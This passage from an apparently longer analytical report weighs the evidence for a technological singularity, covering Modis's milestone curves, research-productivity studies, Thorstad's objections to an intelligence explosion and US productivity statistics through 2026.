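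In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, also from 2006, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested a reason for the density. He had found a similar pattern, with the gaps between events shrinking towards a date around 2040, but he warned that it might reflect how people remember. People may give about as much memory to the past decade as to the century before it, or to the thousand years before that. Kurzweil's use of fifteen lists does not rule out this explanation, because modern authors wrote all of them and would share the bias.

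Modis considered the same possibility after a woman told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it mattered as much as the Internet. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he replies that a milestone of the highest importance is unlikely to be forgotten, particularly one since the Renaissance. This is plausible for the past five hundred years, but that period contains only a handful of milestones.

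### Modis's missing milestones

Modis thinks these milestones show the first half of a logistic curve. He grouped the events on his lists into 28 milestones. The last, dated 1995, combines the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one, and he assumes all 28 are equally important, so each change equals a constant divided by the gap that follows. In his published figures the constant is about 1, so a change of 0.0223 means a gap of 45 years. Modis calls this change "complexity", but he has no measure of it apart from the dates.

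He fitted two curves to the changes. One is exponential, with each milestone bringing about 2.1 times as much change as the one before. The other is bell-shaped, because it follows the growth rate of a logistic curve. Both describe most of the history well. They differ mainly in the last gap, from the cluster of nuclear energy, the transistor and DNA around 1950 to the Internet in 1995. That gap was 45 years, while the exponential curve implies about 29. The two curves give very different dates for what comes next.

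| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) updated the work for a 2021 symposium. The exponential fit had predicted five milestones for the previous twenty years, but he saw none that compared with the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He concluded that the logistic curve was right and that change would soon begin to slow.

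The missing milestones count against the exponential fit, but that curve is not really Kurzweil's forecast. He wrote in 2001 that growth rates stay finite, and his date is 2045, whereas the fitted curve reaches infinity around 2022. If change multiplies by 2.1 at every milestone, the gaps between milestones shrink by the same factor. Gaps of 6.5 years, 3.1 years, 1.5 years and so on add up to only about twelve years, however many there are, so a curve that is exponential in the number of milestones is hyperbolic in calendar time. Modis also admitted in 2012 that the exponential date could easily be wrong by more than twenty years, so the missing milestones were weaker evidence in 2021 than he suggested.

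After the recent advances in AI, Modis now counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years before the logistic forecast and fourteen years after the exponential one. The exponential curve still does worse, since it predicted an endless series of milestones by then and only one appeared. But the logistic curve was also wrong, because change came faster than it predicted.

Modis responded by refitting the curve to 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. The new fit puts the next milestone in about 2050 to 2052 and the one after that between 2085 and 2092. By his account, everything before the Renaissance follows a plain exponential, so the evidence for a slowdown lies in the five gaps between milestones since then. These are about 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years long, and the most recent is the shortest. A curve with three adjustable constants can fit five gaps without providing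 much evidence about the length of the sixth.

The new curve predicts that two milestones will never come less than about 27 years apart, the gap that corresponds to its highest point. Another milestone comparable to AI or the Internet in the 2030s would contradict it. But this test depends on what counts as a milestone. Modis groups nearby events together, and his cluster for modern physics contains 19 of them. If AI transforms several sciences over the next decade, he could list those changes as separate milestones, which would refute his curve, or as parts of the one in 2023, which would preserve it.

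Modis's theoretical reason for a bell shape comes from physics. When cream mixes into coffee, the pattern is simple at first, becomes intricate as the swirls spread, and is simple again once the mixture is uniform. Disorder rises throughout, but complexity rises and then falls. This describes a closed system, and Modis accepts that the world his milestones describe is an open one. The comparison also gives no reason for the peak to come now instead of in a thousand years. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, is more cautious. He still fits the same curve, but calls it an open question whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

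He also observes there that the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, about 25 years before his complexity curve did. That gap is roughly the time a newborn needs to grow up and contribute, though he doesn't claim that this proves a cause. If people do drive innovation, as Kremer also thought, the slowdown may not apply once AI systems do a large share of the research.

### When a ceiling becomes visible

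Kurzweil often describes technology as approaching the "knee" of an exponential curve, where growth suddenly becomes steep. Modis points out that an exponential has no knee. It is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and on an ordinary scale the apparent bend moves with the range of the vertical axis. The shape of the curve therefore gives no reason to expect growth to become explosive in the 2040s rather than in any other decade.

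Modis also calculated how far a logistic curve must rise before it can be distinguished from an exponential. When the logistic curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by p/(1 − p). The difference is 11% at a tenth of the ceiling, 33% at a quarter and 100% at half. Modis thinks most people would notice a difference of 15%, which occurs at 13% of the ceiling. In practice the difference can take longer to notice, because an exponential with a slightly lower growth rate can be fitted to the same early data. He found that an exponential described cumulative US oil production well until 1951, when production had reached about a fifth of its projected ceiling.

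The next table shows how little early data reveal about the height of a ceiling. In each row, the quantity is now 10 and would grow by 7% a year without a ceiling.

| Ceiling | Growth rate now | Years until halfway to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3% | 31 |
| 1,000 | 6.93% | 66 |
| 10,000 | 6.993% | 99 |

The dates in the second and third rows differ by more than thirty years, but telling the rows apart would require measuring growth to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. No list of historical milestones is nearly that precise. Neither forecasters who see exponential growth nor critics who expect a ceiling can tell from the curve how close a ceiling is.

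Modis's own record illustrates this. He fitted a logistic curve to AIDS data up to 1988 and correctly predicted that the disease would level off at just over 2% of US deaths in the 1990s. But in 2012 he thought US Internet use had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, and more than 90% of Americans now use it. He also expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise by a further factor of less than eight. Nvidia's largest chip had 7.1 billion in 2012, and each of the two dies in its Blackwell processor of 2024 has 104 billion, almost fifteen times as many.

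Modis fitted logistic curves to world population and got two ceilings. The curve fitted to data since 1950 levels off at 9 billion in 2040, while the one fitted to data since the time of Christ rises to 1,750 billion by 2700. He put the uncertainty of the second figure at up to 75% either way, which is far too little to reconcile the two. He explains the discrepancy by saying that growth can come as a series of small S-curves inside a larger one. Kurzweil describes successive computing technologies in much the same way, but expects the larger curve to keep rising until after the singularity. The data on the small curves don't show whether Modis or Kurzweil is right about the larger one.

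### Jumps and guesses

The economist Robin Hanson drew almost the opposite conclusion from economic history. His 2000 paper *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* described two million years of world output as a few long periods of steady exponential growth separated by sudden accelerations. Output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Farming therefore sped up growth by a factor of about 280, and industry by a further 60. Another jump in that range would make the world economy double every three weeks to three months.

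On this account, the failure of growth to accelerate since the 1960s is no evidence against a singularity, because growth was also fairly steady for thousands of years before the last jump. But steady growth also gives no sign of when the next jump will come. Hanson noted that each period had multiplied output by a few hundred before the next began, which would put another jump within about a century if the pattern held. He called this only a weak suggestion. It rests on two past jumps, and nothing about them shows that there must be a third. The case for a third depends on identifying a cause, such as machines that can do most human work, and that cause then supports the case more than the pattern does.

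Both the hyperbola and Hanson's periods depend on estimates of population or output in the distant past, before anyone measured them. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that most of these estimates are too unreliable to show whether growth was speeding up gradually. The rise in growth rates over the past few centuries is well documented, but a single acceleration around the Industrial Revolution could explain it.

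Estimates of world population at the time of Christ vary widely. The formula from 1960 gives 95 million, Modis uses about 150 million, and other common estimates go up to 300 million. Yakovenko's data put the population at 580 million in 1693. Average growth in between was about 0.08% a year if the starting figure was 150 million, but only 0.04% if it was 300 million. These estimates are too imprecise to test a theory that growth rose steadily over those centuries.

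Yakovenko's switch around 1693 looks more like Garfinkel's single acceleration than a smooth hyperbola, although the estimate relies on some of the same doubtful early figures. If the Industrial Revolution was a single event, history contains one great modern acceleration and no long trend towards infinity. AI could still cause another acceleration, but people who expect one would have to base their case on what AI can do.

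### Dates and ceilings

The doubts about the old data and the milestone lists remove a reason to expect a singularity in a particular decade, but they do not imply a later one. They only partly weaken the support for Kurzweil's date of 2045, since he calculated it from the price of computing, and they do not affect Good's argument.

Modis's fitted ceiling would rule out a singularity if correct. Major changes would never come less than about 27 years apart, and the gaps would soon lengthen to a lifetime, a pace people could easily follow. But Modis chose a bell-shaped curve before fitting it, as Huebner did for his own ceiling, and the first milestone after Modis's fit came a decade earlier than his curve predicted.

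The population forecast failed because people stopped having more children as output grew, a change that even a carefully fitted curve could not have revealed before 1960. Any date for a singularity similarly depends on how many researchers, human or artificial, are working and how much each achieves.

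## Research productivity and the arguments built on it

Huebner divided inventions by world population. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues, instead divided progress by research effort and found that each unit of effort now achieves far less than it once did. The philosopher David Thorstad has since used this result to argue against an intelligence explosion. Paul Allen had made a related argument about brain science in 2011.

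### Growth per researcher

Bloom and colleagues start from an equation that is common in growth economics:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers once raised a crop's yield by 2% a year and the same 2% now takes 4,000, research productivity has fallen by three-quarters. According to *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the US think tank EIG, Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of researchers by dividing total research spending by the average cost of a skilled worker, so their count of "effective" researchers includes equipment as well as people.

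Their best-known example is Moore's law. The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as at the start, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. The magazine Asterisk gives similar results for American farming and for the economy as a whole.

| | Period | Rise in research effort | Growth rate |
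|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | steady, 35% a year |
| Yields of major US crops | 1969–2009 | 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop | steady, about 1.5% a year |
| US productivity | since the 1930s | about 20-fold | slower than before |

According to a web summary of *Ideas are getting harder to find*, research effort across the whole economy rose 23-fold while research productivity fell 41-fold. These figures imply that growth fell by a little under half, so most of the measured decline in productivity comes from the rise in effort.

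Bloom and colleagues also studied medicine, but the most striking figures come from earlier work on drugs. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a finding that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Some of that fall is due to stricter safety trials, which make drugs more expensive to approve but no harder to discover.

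These results invalidate any forecast that extends a past trend while holding research effort constant. Chip density doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. If companies had kept research at its 1971 level, each doubling would have taken about 14% longer than the one before. Chip density would have doubled about ten times by 2014, increasing roughly a thousandfold instead of three-million-fold, and the next doubling would have taken about eight years. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, this slowdown corresponds to an r of about 0.8.

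Chip density avoided this slowdown because the industry kept spending more. In an earlier version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues likewise attributed exponential growth to large increases in research effort that offset its falling productivity. Steady exponential growth can therefore continue for decades while research productivity falls.

Kurzweil's forecast is fairly compatible with this finding because his equations already include growing spending on computing, but that spending would have to keep growing. If chips kept getting harder to improve at the same rate, doubling their density every two years until 2045 would require research effort to rise to about eight times its 2014 level.

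### Fewer ideas or less growth?

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. Asterisk gives the example of farmers who don't buy better seeds, perhaps because they haven't heard of the seeds or think they're risky. Yields would then stagnate even if plant breeders were as productive as ever.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, used patents to measure ideas separately. They followed patenting by all US firms over 45 years and examined the links from research to patents and from patents to growth in a firm's labour productivity. Neither link has clearly weakened. Firms get more patents per unit of research on average than they used to, and growth in a firm's patents is still associated with growth in its productivity about as strongly as before. The growth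 that remains after allowing for patents has declined, which EIG describes as a downward trend common to all firms.

Asterisk reports more detail from a 2025 version of the study. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50% since 1977, though the figures vary too much to be sure of any rise. To check whether patents had become more trivial, Fort and colleagues counted "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Firms were producing three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. But the average patent's stock market value had fallen.

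Asterisk concludes that markets have become worse at rewarding good ideas. EIG suggests that ideas may spread more slowly between firms, that the labour force is growing more slowly, or that large companies use political influence to hold back competitors. Fort and colleagues find a decline common to all firms but don't identify its cause, so their results don't rule out any of these explanations.

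The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. If chip companies spent 18 times as much and obtained 18 times as many patents, but chips improved by only the same percentage as before, Fort and colleagues would find no decline in patents per dollar, while Bloom and colleagues would find an 18-fold decline in research productivity. The steady link between patents and productivity doesn't settle the matter, because it relates growth in patents to growth in productivity. Going from 10 patents to 20 is the same growth as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but it takes 10 more patents rather than 1,000 more.

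Weak markets are also a poor explanation for chips, since transistor density is a physical property of the product. The challenge from Fort and colleagues is stronger for the whole economy, where growth depends on many things besides research.

The dispute matters for what AI researchers could achieve. As EIG points out, if low productivity per researcher is the main constraint on growth, adding more researchers would help, and AI could supply millions. If something else is holding firms back, AI could produce many more ideas without causing an economic boom. Bloom and colleagues' result is therefore more compatible with an explosion in output than Fort and colleagues' is, even though critics of the singularity cite it more readily.

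### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011 that the singularity was a very long way off. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reprints long extracts from their article and from Kurzweil's reply. Allen and Greaves objected that Kurzweil's laws merely generalise from past rates of progress, and so "will work until they don't". They also thought faster hardware would not be enough, because it would only run existing software faster. A singularity would need much more intelligent software, which they believed nobody could write without first understanding the foundations of human cognition.

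They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*, they argued that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. Their main example was the brain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that it gets harder to understand as researchers learn more, because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. They thought even a complete map of the brain would not be enough to understand it and, in a comparison reported in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, noted that a diagram of a bird's anatomy does not explain how the bird flies.

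Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book. He compared his law with the laws of thermodynamics, which predict the behaviour of a gas very precisely although nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. Similarly, he argued, the overall trend in computing is predictable even though individual projects are not. He also restated his view that new technologies take over as old ones reach their limits.

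The comparison with gases is weak because nobody has derived Kurzweil's law from the behaviour of inventors, as physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the random motion of an enormous number of molecules. Computing has also gone through only a handful of basic technologies, so there is little reason to expect a failure in one to average out against successes in others.

Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must fit in the genome, which he put at only tens of millions of bytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the same patterns must repeat many times. This is a good answer to the idea that every neural circuit has a separate design. But a short design can still be hard to discover, just as a safe's six-digit combination can take days to find by trial and error.

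Others denied that anyone had to understand the brain. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning technology lets people model systems they don't understand. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three possible sources of the software, all of which must fail for Allen and Greaves's conclusion to hold: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or the creation of something equivalent from scratch.

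Building AI from scratch has since produced very capable systems. Developers train large neural networks, which resemble the brain only loosely, on huge amounts of text and other data. Training sets the billions of numbers that govern a network's behaviour, so programmers do not need to know in advance how it will solve a problem. Researchers built these systems without a full theory of the brain, which they still lack, and can only partly explain how the systems work. This progress undermines the central premise of the 2011 article, that scientific understanding had to come first.

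Kurzweil had expected the software to come from brain science, and that did not happen either. But he also remarked in his reply that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. That remark has held up better than his argument about the genome.

Allen and Greaves could still be right that there will be no singularity by 2045, but they would need another reason. The only part of their complexity brake argument that still holds is the general claim that a field gets harder as it advances. Chip density kept doubling for more than forty years even though chips also got steadily harder to improve.

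### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond the average person's. These reasons are meant to place the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion, not to show that one is physically impossible.

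He begins with the burden of proof, arguing that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a machine's intelligence rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Exponential growth of 2% a year would take almost 350 years to produce the same gain.

Thorstad finds the evidence for such rapid growth thin. Chalmers, for example, argued that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person enabled Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. It is also unclear why the difference between Turing and an average person should count as small.

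That criticism of Chalmers is convincing, but how extraordinary an explosion seems depends on what it is compared with. A thousandfold rise in months looks absurd beside income per head in the United States, which has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half. However, people did almost all the research in that period. If machines take over research, the supply of researchers could grow at an unprecedented rate, so past growth is a less reliable guide.

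Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Besides chips and drugs, he cites farm research in rich countries, where spending rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991 while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

One reply is that AI would multiply the number of researchers as well as use up the easy ideas. Thorstad anticipates part of this reply, arguing that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so the easy ideas would be gone for machines too. He allows that machines would be better than humans at absorbing the growing stock of knowledge that research requires.

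Thorstad is right that using machines would not bring back the easy discoveries. But growth also depends on research effort, and he notes that his claim concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves. In an intelligence explosion, that amount would grow. If each doubling of ability doubles research effort but makes the next doubling 14% harder, as with chips, the next doubling takes 43% less time than the last. If effort still doubles but the next doubling is three times as hard, it takes 50% more time.

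The difference between effort per doubling and effort per unit weakens Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom. Bostrom assumed that a roughly constant design effort had doubled machine capacity every 18 months, and concluded that each additional unit of intelligence takes less effort than the last. Thorstad correctly objects that the effort was not constant, because chip research grew 18-fold. He infers that hardware had become harder to improve, and that Bostrom's model would therefore not produce even exponential growth.

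However, the 18-fold rise is in the effort needed to double transistor density, whereas Bostrom's model uses the effort needed to add one more unit. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors to a given area as a doubling in 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. With this correction, the growth exponent in Bostrom's model drops only from 2 to about 1.8, and growth is still hyperbolic. Thorstad's conclusion holds only if intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware, which he argues separately.

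Bottlenecks are harder to overcome. If programmers cannot speed up the part of an algorithm that takes a tenth of its running time, the whole algorithm can run at most ten times faster. Thorstad suggests that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and he doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

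The bottleneck argument stands up better to the main reply than the argument that ideas are getting harder to find, because extra AI researchers would be little help with a factory that takes years to build. But progress could still speed up greatly before reaching the bottleneck. A tenfold increase in its rate would fit a decade of progress into a year, even if progress could then get no faster. Thorstad also gives little evidence that AI software is near its limit, and algorithmic efficiency has recently improved about threefold a year, which suggests that it is not.

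The reply about extra researchers also fails to overcome physical limits, because no number of researchers can change the laws of physics. Thorstad points out that packing more transistors into a chip creates problems of energy and heat, and that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Growth of any kind must eventually meet limits like these. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits human-level intelligence on far less power than a data centre uses. We cannot tell from the limits of one chip design how far beyond the human level the final limit lies.

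Thorstad's last reason is that ability rises more slowly than the inputs that produce it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. Thorstad also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, though few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

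Whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, every 400 points of advantage multiplies the odds in a player's favour by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds against a fixed opponent. There is no particular reason to treat either scale as the measure of intelligence. Good's feedback loop depends on how much useful research a system can do, which a chess rating does not measure.

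In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the writer Ramez Naam gives an example of shrinking gains. He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could design an AI only 19% more intelligent than itself, and no later AI would ever be more than twice as intelligent as the first.

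The example assumes that a designer's intelligence sets a ceiling on what it can design, however long it works. Engineering does not usually have such a ceiling. Chip designers were presumably no more intelligent in 2014 than in 1971, but they kept improving on earlier designs.

### A thousand copies of one researcher

More computing power can increase research effort without making any machine cleverer, because it can run more copies of the same AI. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought rely on this in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), their response to Thorstad and other critics. They assume by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute.

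When Kirk-Giannini posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that copies of an AI are identical, whereas human researchers each bring their own training and ideas. The commenter also pointed out that giving a model exponentially more computing power yields only linear gains in accuracy, a point close to Thorstad's last reason.

Kirk-Giannini answered that accuracy on one task was the wrong comparison, because copies can work on many tasks at once. He imagined copying a talented engineer called Ava. The copies would start with the same background, but they could retrain and develop new ideas of their own. A company that hired more people instead would draw on a limited pool of talent, so its later recruits would be worse on average. The commenter accepted that a couple of extra Avas might each contribute as much as the original, but thought that a company made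 up only of Avas would share her blind spots and lack the disagreements that move science forward.

The two therefore differ mainly over large numbers of copies, where no human example can settle the question. Developers could reduce the problem by training different models, though models trained on similar data may still share many errors. Some loss from copying would not by itself stop the feedback. If twice as many copies did only 50% more useful research, and problems got harder at the rate they did for chips, the next doubling of ability would still take 24% less time than the last. If problems got harder faster than that, the same loss could make progress slow down instead of speeding up.

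### A burst instead of an explosion

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also question how much growth a singularity needs. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, takes a similar position. It treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI systems enough to affect their safety. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version, with evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

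Thorstad concedes that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten progress that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His objection concerns growth over many orders of magnitude, during which even a small decline in productivity would compound.

A burst could still be very large. Suppose a technology doubles in performance every two years, and each doubling takes 14% more research effort than the last. AI then multiplies research effort by ten, once, with no growth afterwards. Performance would double almost four times in the first year. Progress would gradually slow, returning to its old pace about 13 years after the burst began, when the technology would be some 140,000 times better. If each doubling instead took twice as much effort as the last, the burst would end in less than three years with a tenfold gain.

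Neither case is an intelligence explosion in Thorstad's sense, because growth slows from the start. The larger one could still fit von Neumann's description of change too fast for human life to continue as before, if the better technology made enough difference. Physical limits would probably come too late to prevent a burst, but an early bottleneck could do so, for example if thousands of AI researchers had to wait for computers to run their experiments.

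### How long the delay could be

How much the growing difficulty of finding ideas affects the date of a singularity depends on how quickly research effort grows. The table shows how long a technology that now doubles every two years would take to double another twenty times, a millionfold improvement. Each doubling requires 14% more effort than the last in the middle column, as with chips, and twice as much effort as the last in the right-hand column.

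| Yearly growth in research effort | Time if each doubling is 14% harder | Time if each doubling is twice as hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 200 years | about 3 million years |
| 7% | 40 years | 180 years |
| 25% | 17 years | 60 years |
| 100% | 7 years | 21 years |
| 900% (tenfold) | 3 years | 7 years |

If effort stays constant while difficulty rises steeply, the improvement is delayed so long that it is effectively ruled out. In every other case, the improvement arrives eventually, and faster growth in effort can make up for much harder problems. Human research effort has grown by several per cent a year at best over long periods, and it cannot indefinitely outgrow the economy that pays for it. If people continue to do all the research, dates based on past trends are therefore probably too early.

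AI could move research into the lower rows, because developers can add computers much faster than countries can train scientists. The times in those rows are optimistic, since they leave out bottlenecks and assume that every extra researcher is as useful as the last. Difficulty may also rise at a different rate in AI research than it did for chips or crops, and a forecaster would need to know that rate and the future growth of research effort to defend a particular date.

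## National economic statistics

National statistics on output and productivity show whether new technology is making an economy grow faster. Kurzweil forecasts that technology will improve at an accelerating pace, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* points out that this should make the growth rate of income rise. In the United States, however, productivity growth has mostly been slower since about 1970 than it was before.

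### Gordon's slowdown

Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) documented the slowdown using two measures. Labour productivity is the average output per hour of work. Total factor productivity is the part of labour productivity growth that remains after allowing for more equipment and better-educated workers, and economists often treat it as a rough measure of innovation.

| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour | Yearly growth in total factor productivity |
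|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.50% | 0.46% |
| 1920–1970 | 2.82% | 1.89% |
| 1970–2014 | 1.62% | 0.64% |

The last row does not show a brief recovery in productivity growth. Total factor productivity grew by 0.57% a year until 1994, by 1.03% from 1994 to 2004, when companies adopted the internet, and by only 0.40% from 2004 to 2014.

Gordon's explanation is that electricity, cars, running water and modern medicine changed almost every part of life and could do so only once, whereas computers mainly changed communication, entertainment and office work. He expected robots and AI to spread gradually, and projected output per hour to grow 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040.

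These figures show no sign that a singularity is approaching. If computers had been speeding up the whole economy, productivity should have grown faster in their second decade of wide use than in their first. But past growth is a poor guide to sudden changes. Productivity also grew slowly from 1890 to 1920, and an economist who extended that trend would have failed to predict the fastest half-century of growth in the table.

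### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Nobel laureate economist Nordhaus (2021) worked out what the statistics should look like as a singularity approaches. He defined a singularity as the point where economic growth passes 20% a year, which would double output in under four years.

Growth could accelerate if spending shifted towards the products that improve fastest, though even a complete shift would only raise growth to the rate of the fastest industry. The shift requires elastic demand, meaning that purchases rise by a larger percentage than prices fall. Nordhaus found that spending had shifted slightly away from the US industries with the fastest-falling prices, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

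Growth could also become more explosive through production, if companies replace labour with "information capital" such as computers and software. This depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies switch between the two when their relative prices change. With an elasticity of 1.25, a 10% fall in the price of computing relative to wages leads companies to use about 12.5% more computing per worker, so computing takes a growing share of their costs. With an elasticity below 1, its share shrinks, labour becomes a bottleneck, and growth per person eventually stops.

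The growth equation behind this is

output growth = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is capital's share of income, and "effective" capital counts improvements in quality as well as quantity. With an elasticity above 1, α rises towards 1. Companies invest part of the extra output in more capital, so capital also grows faster. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth took off after about 70 years. Workers' share of income dwindled, but their wages rose faster and faster, by 200% a year in year 80. Output in this model never becomes infinite at a finite date, so it is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

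Nordhaus then compared the model with US data. The table gives the results from the working-paper version, whose main series end between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Too close to 1 to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Peaked in the 1950s, slow since 1970 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up about 0.47 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
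| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell slowly | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Up, though the share of computers fell recently | Positive |
| Productivity surges outside information technology, if statistics are missing gains within it | No broad surge | Negative |

Even the two positive results imply a distant date for the singularity. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year once capital receives about 80% of income. If the recent trend continued, the US would reach that share around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a comparable share.

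Nordhaus's dates are less reliable than his results, because he extended steady trends to predict an event he defined by acceleration. His equations also suggest that capital's share would rise slowly at first. If the share starts at 40% and effective capital grows by 12% a year, an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 raises the share by about 0.6 points in the first year. That is close to the 0.47 points he measured, so his model predicts roughly this slow rise decades before the take-off. The productivity test is more informative, because under the same assumptions output would already be growing by almost 5% a year.

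A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, agreed that the tests are evidence against a singularity soon. The commenter doubted some details of the model, including the very high share of information capital, but thought these details made little difference. The commenter would probably put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50% based on economic arguments of this kind alone, but would still give an early one a meaningful probability.

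The model also leaves out Good's mechanism. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, points out that growth accelerates in the model even though the rate of innovation stays constant. Information capital improves by 10% a year however many computers the economy has. Nordhaus therefore tested whether ordinary progress in computing was already leading to an economic take-off, and found little sign that it was. He did not test what would happen if AI sped up AI research.

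### Productivity and data centres since 2025

Newer figures barely change his dates. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of income in non-farm business at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That leaves about 46% for capital, a share that would reach 80% in the late 2090s if it rose by 0.47 percentage points a year.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts current US spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP). Other private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The AI-related categories therefore make up about 13% of private investment. This pattern fits Nordhaus's fifth test, but information capital is still far from dominating the economy.

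Growth in output per hour, the usual measure of productivity, has picked up. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that it was roughly 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, about twice Gordon's projection but below the average for 1920 to 1970. However, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's estimate of total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard companies work their existing staff and machines, grew by only 0.07%.

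CSIS, a Washington think tank, concludes that the apparent technology boom disappears after the adjustment. That slightly overstates the case, because total factor productivity also leaves out what workers gain from having more equipment, and companies were buying computers at a very high rate. Even so, a year of 2.5% growth is ordinary by historical standards. RBC's *Frozen job ladder* reports an annual rate of only 0.8% for the latest quarter it covers, compared with more than 3% a year when computers and the internet spread. Quarterly figures vary too much for a single quarter to establish a trend in either direction.

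Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He estimated the effect of building data centres with the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the US economy, comparing actual investment with its trend from 2015 to 2022. By the third quarter of 2026 the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US output. The buildout had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the accompanying stock market boom, GDP was 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower.

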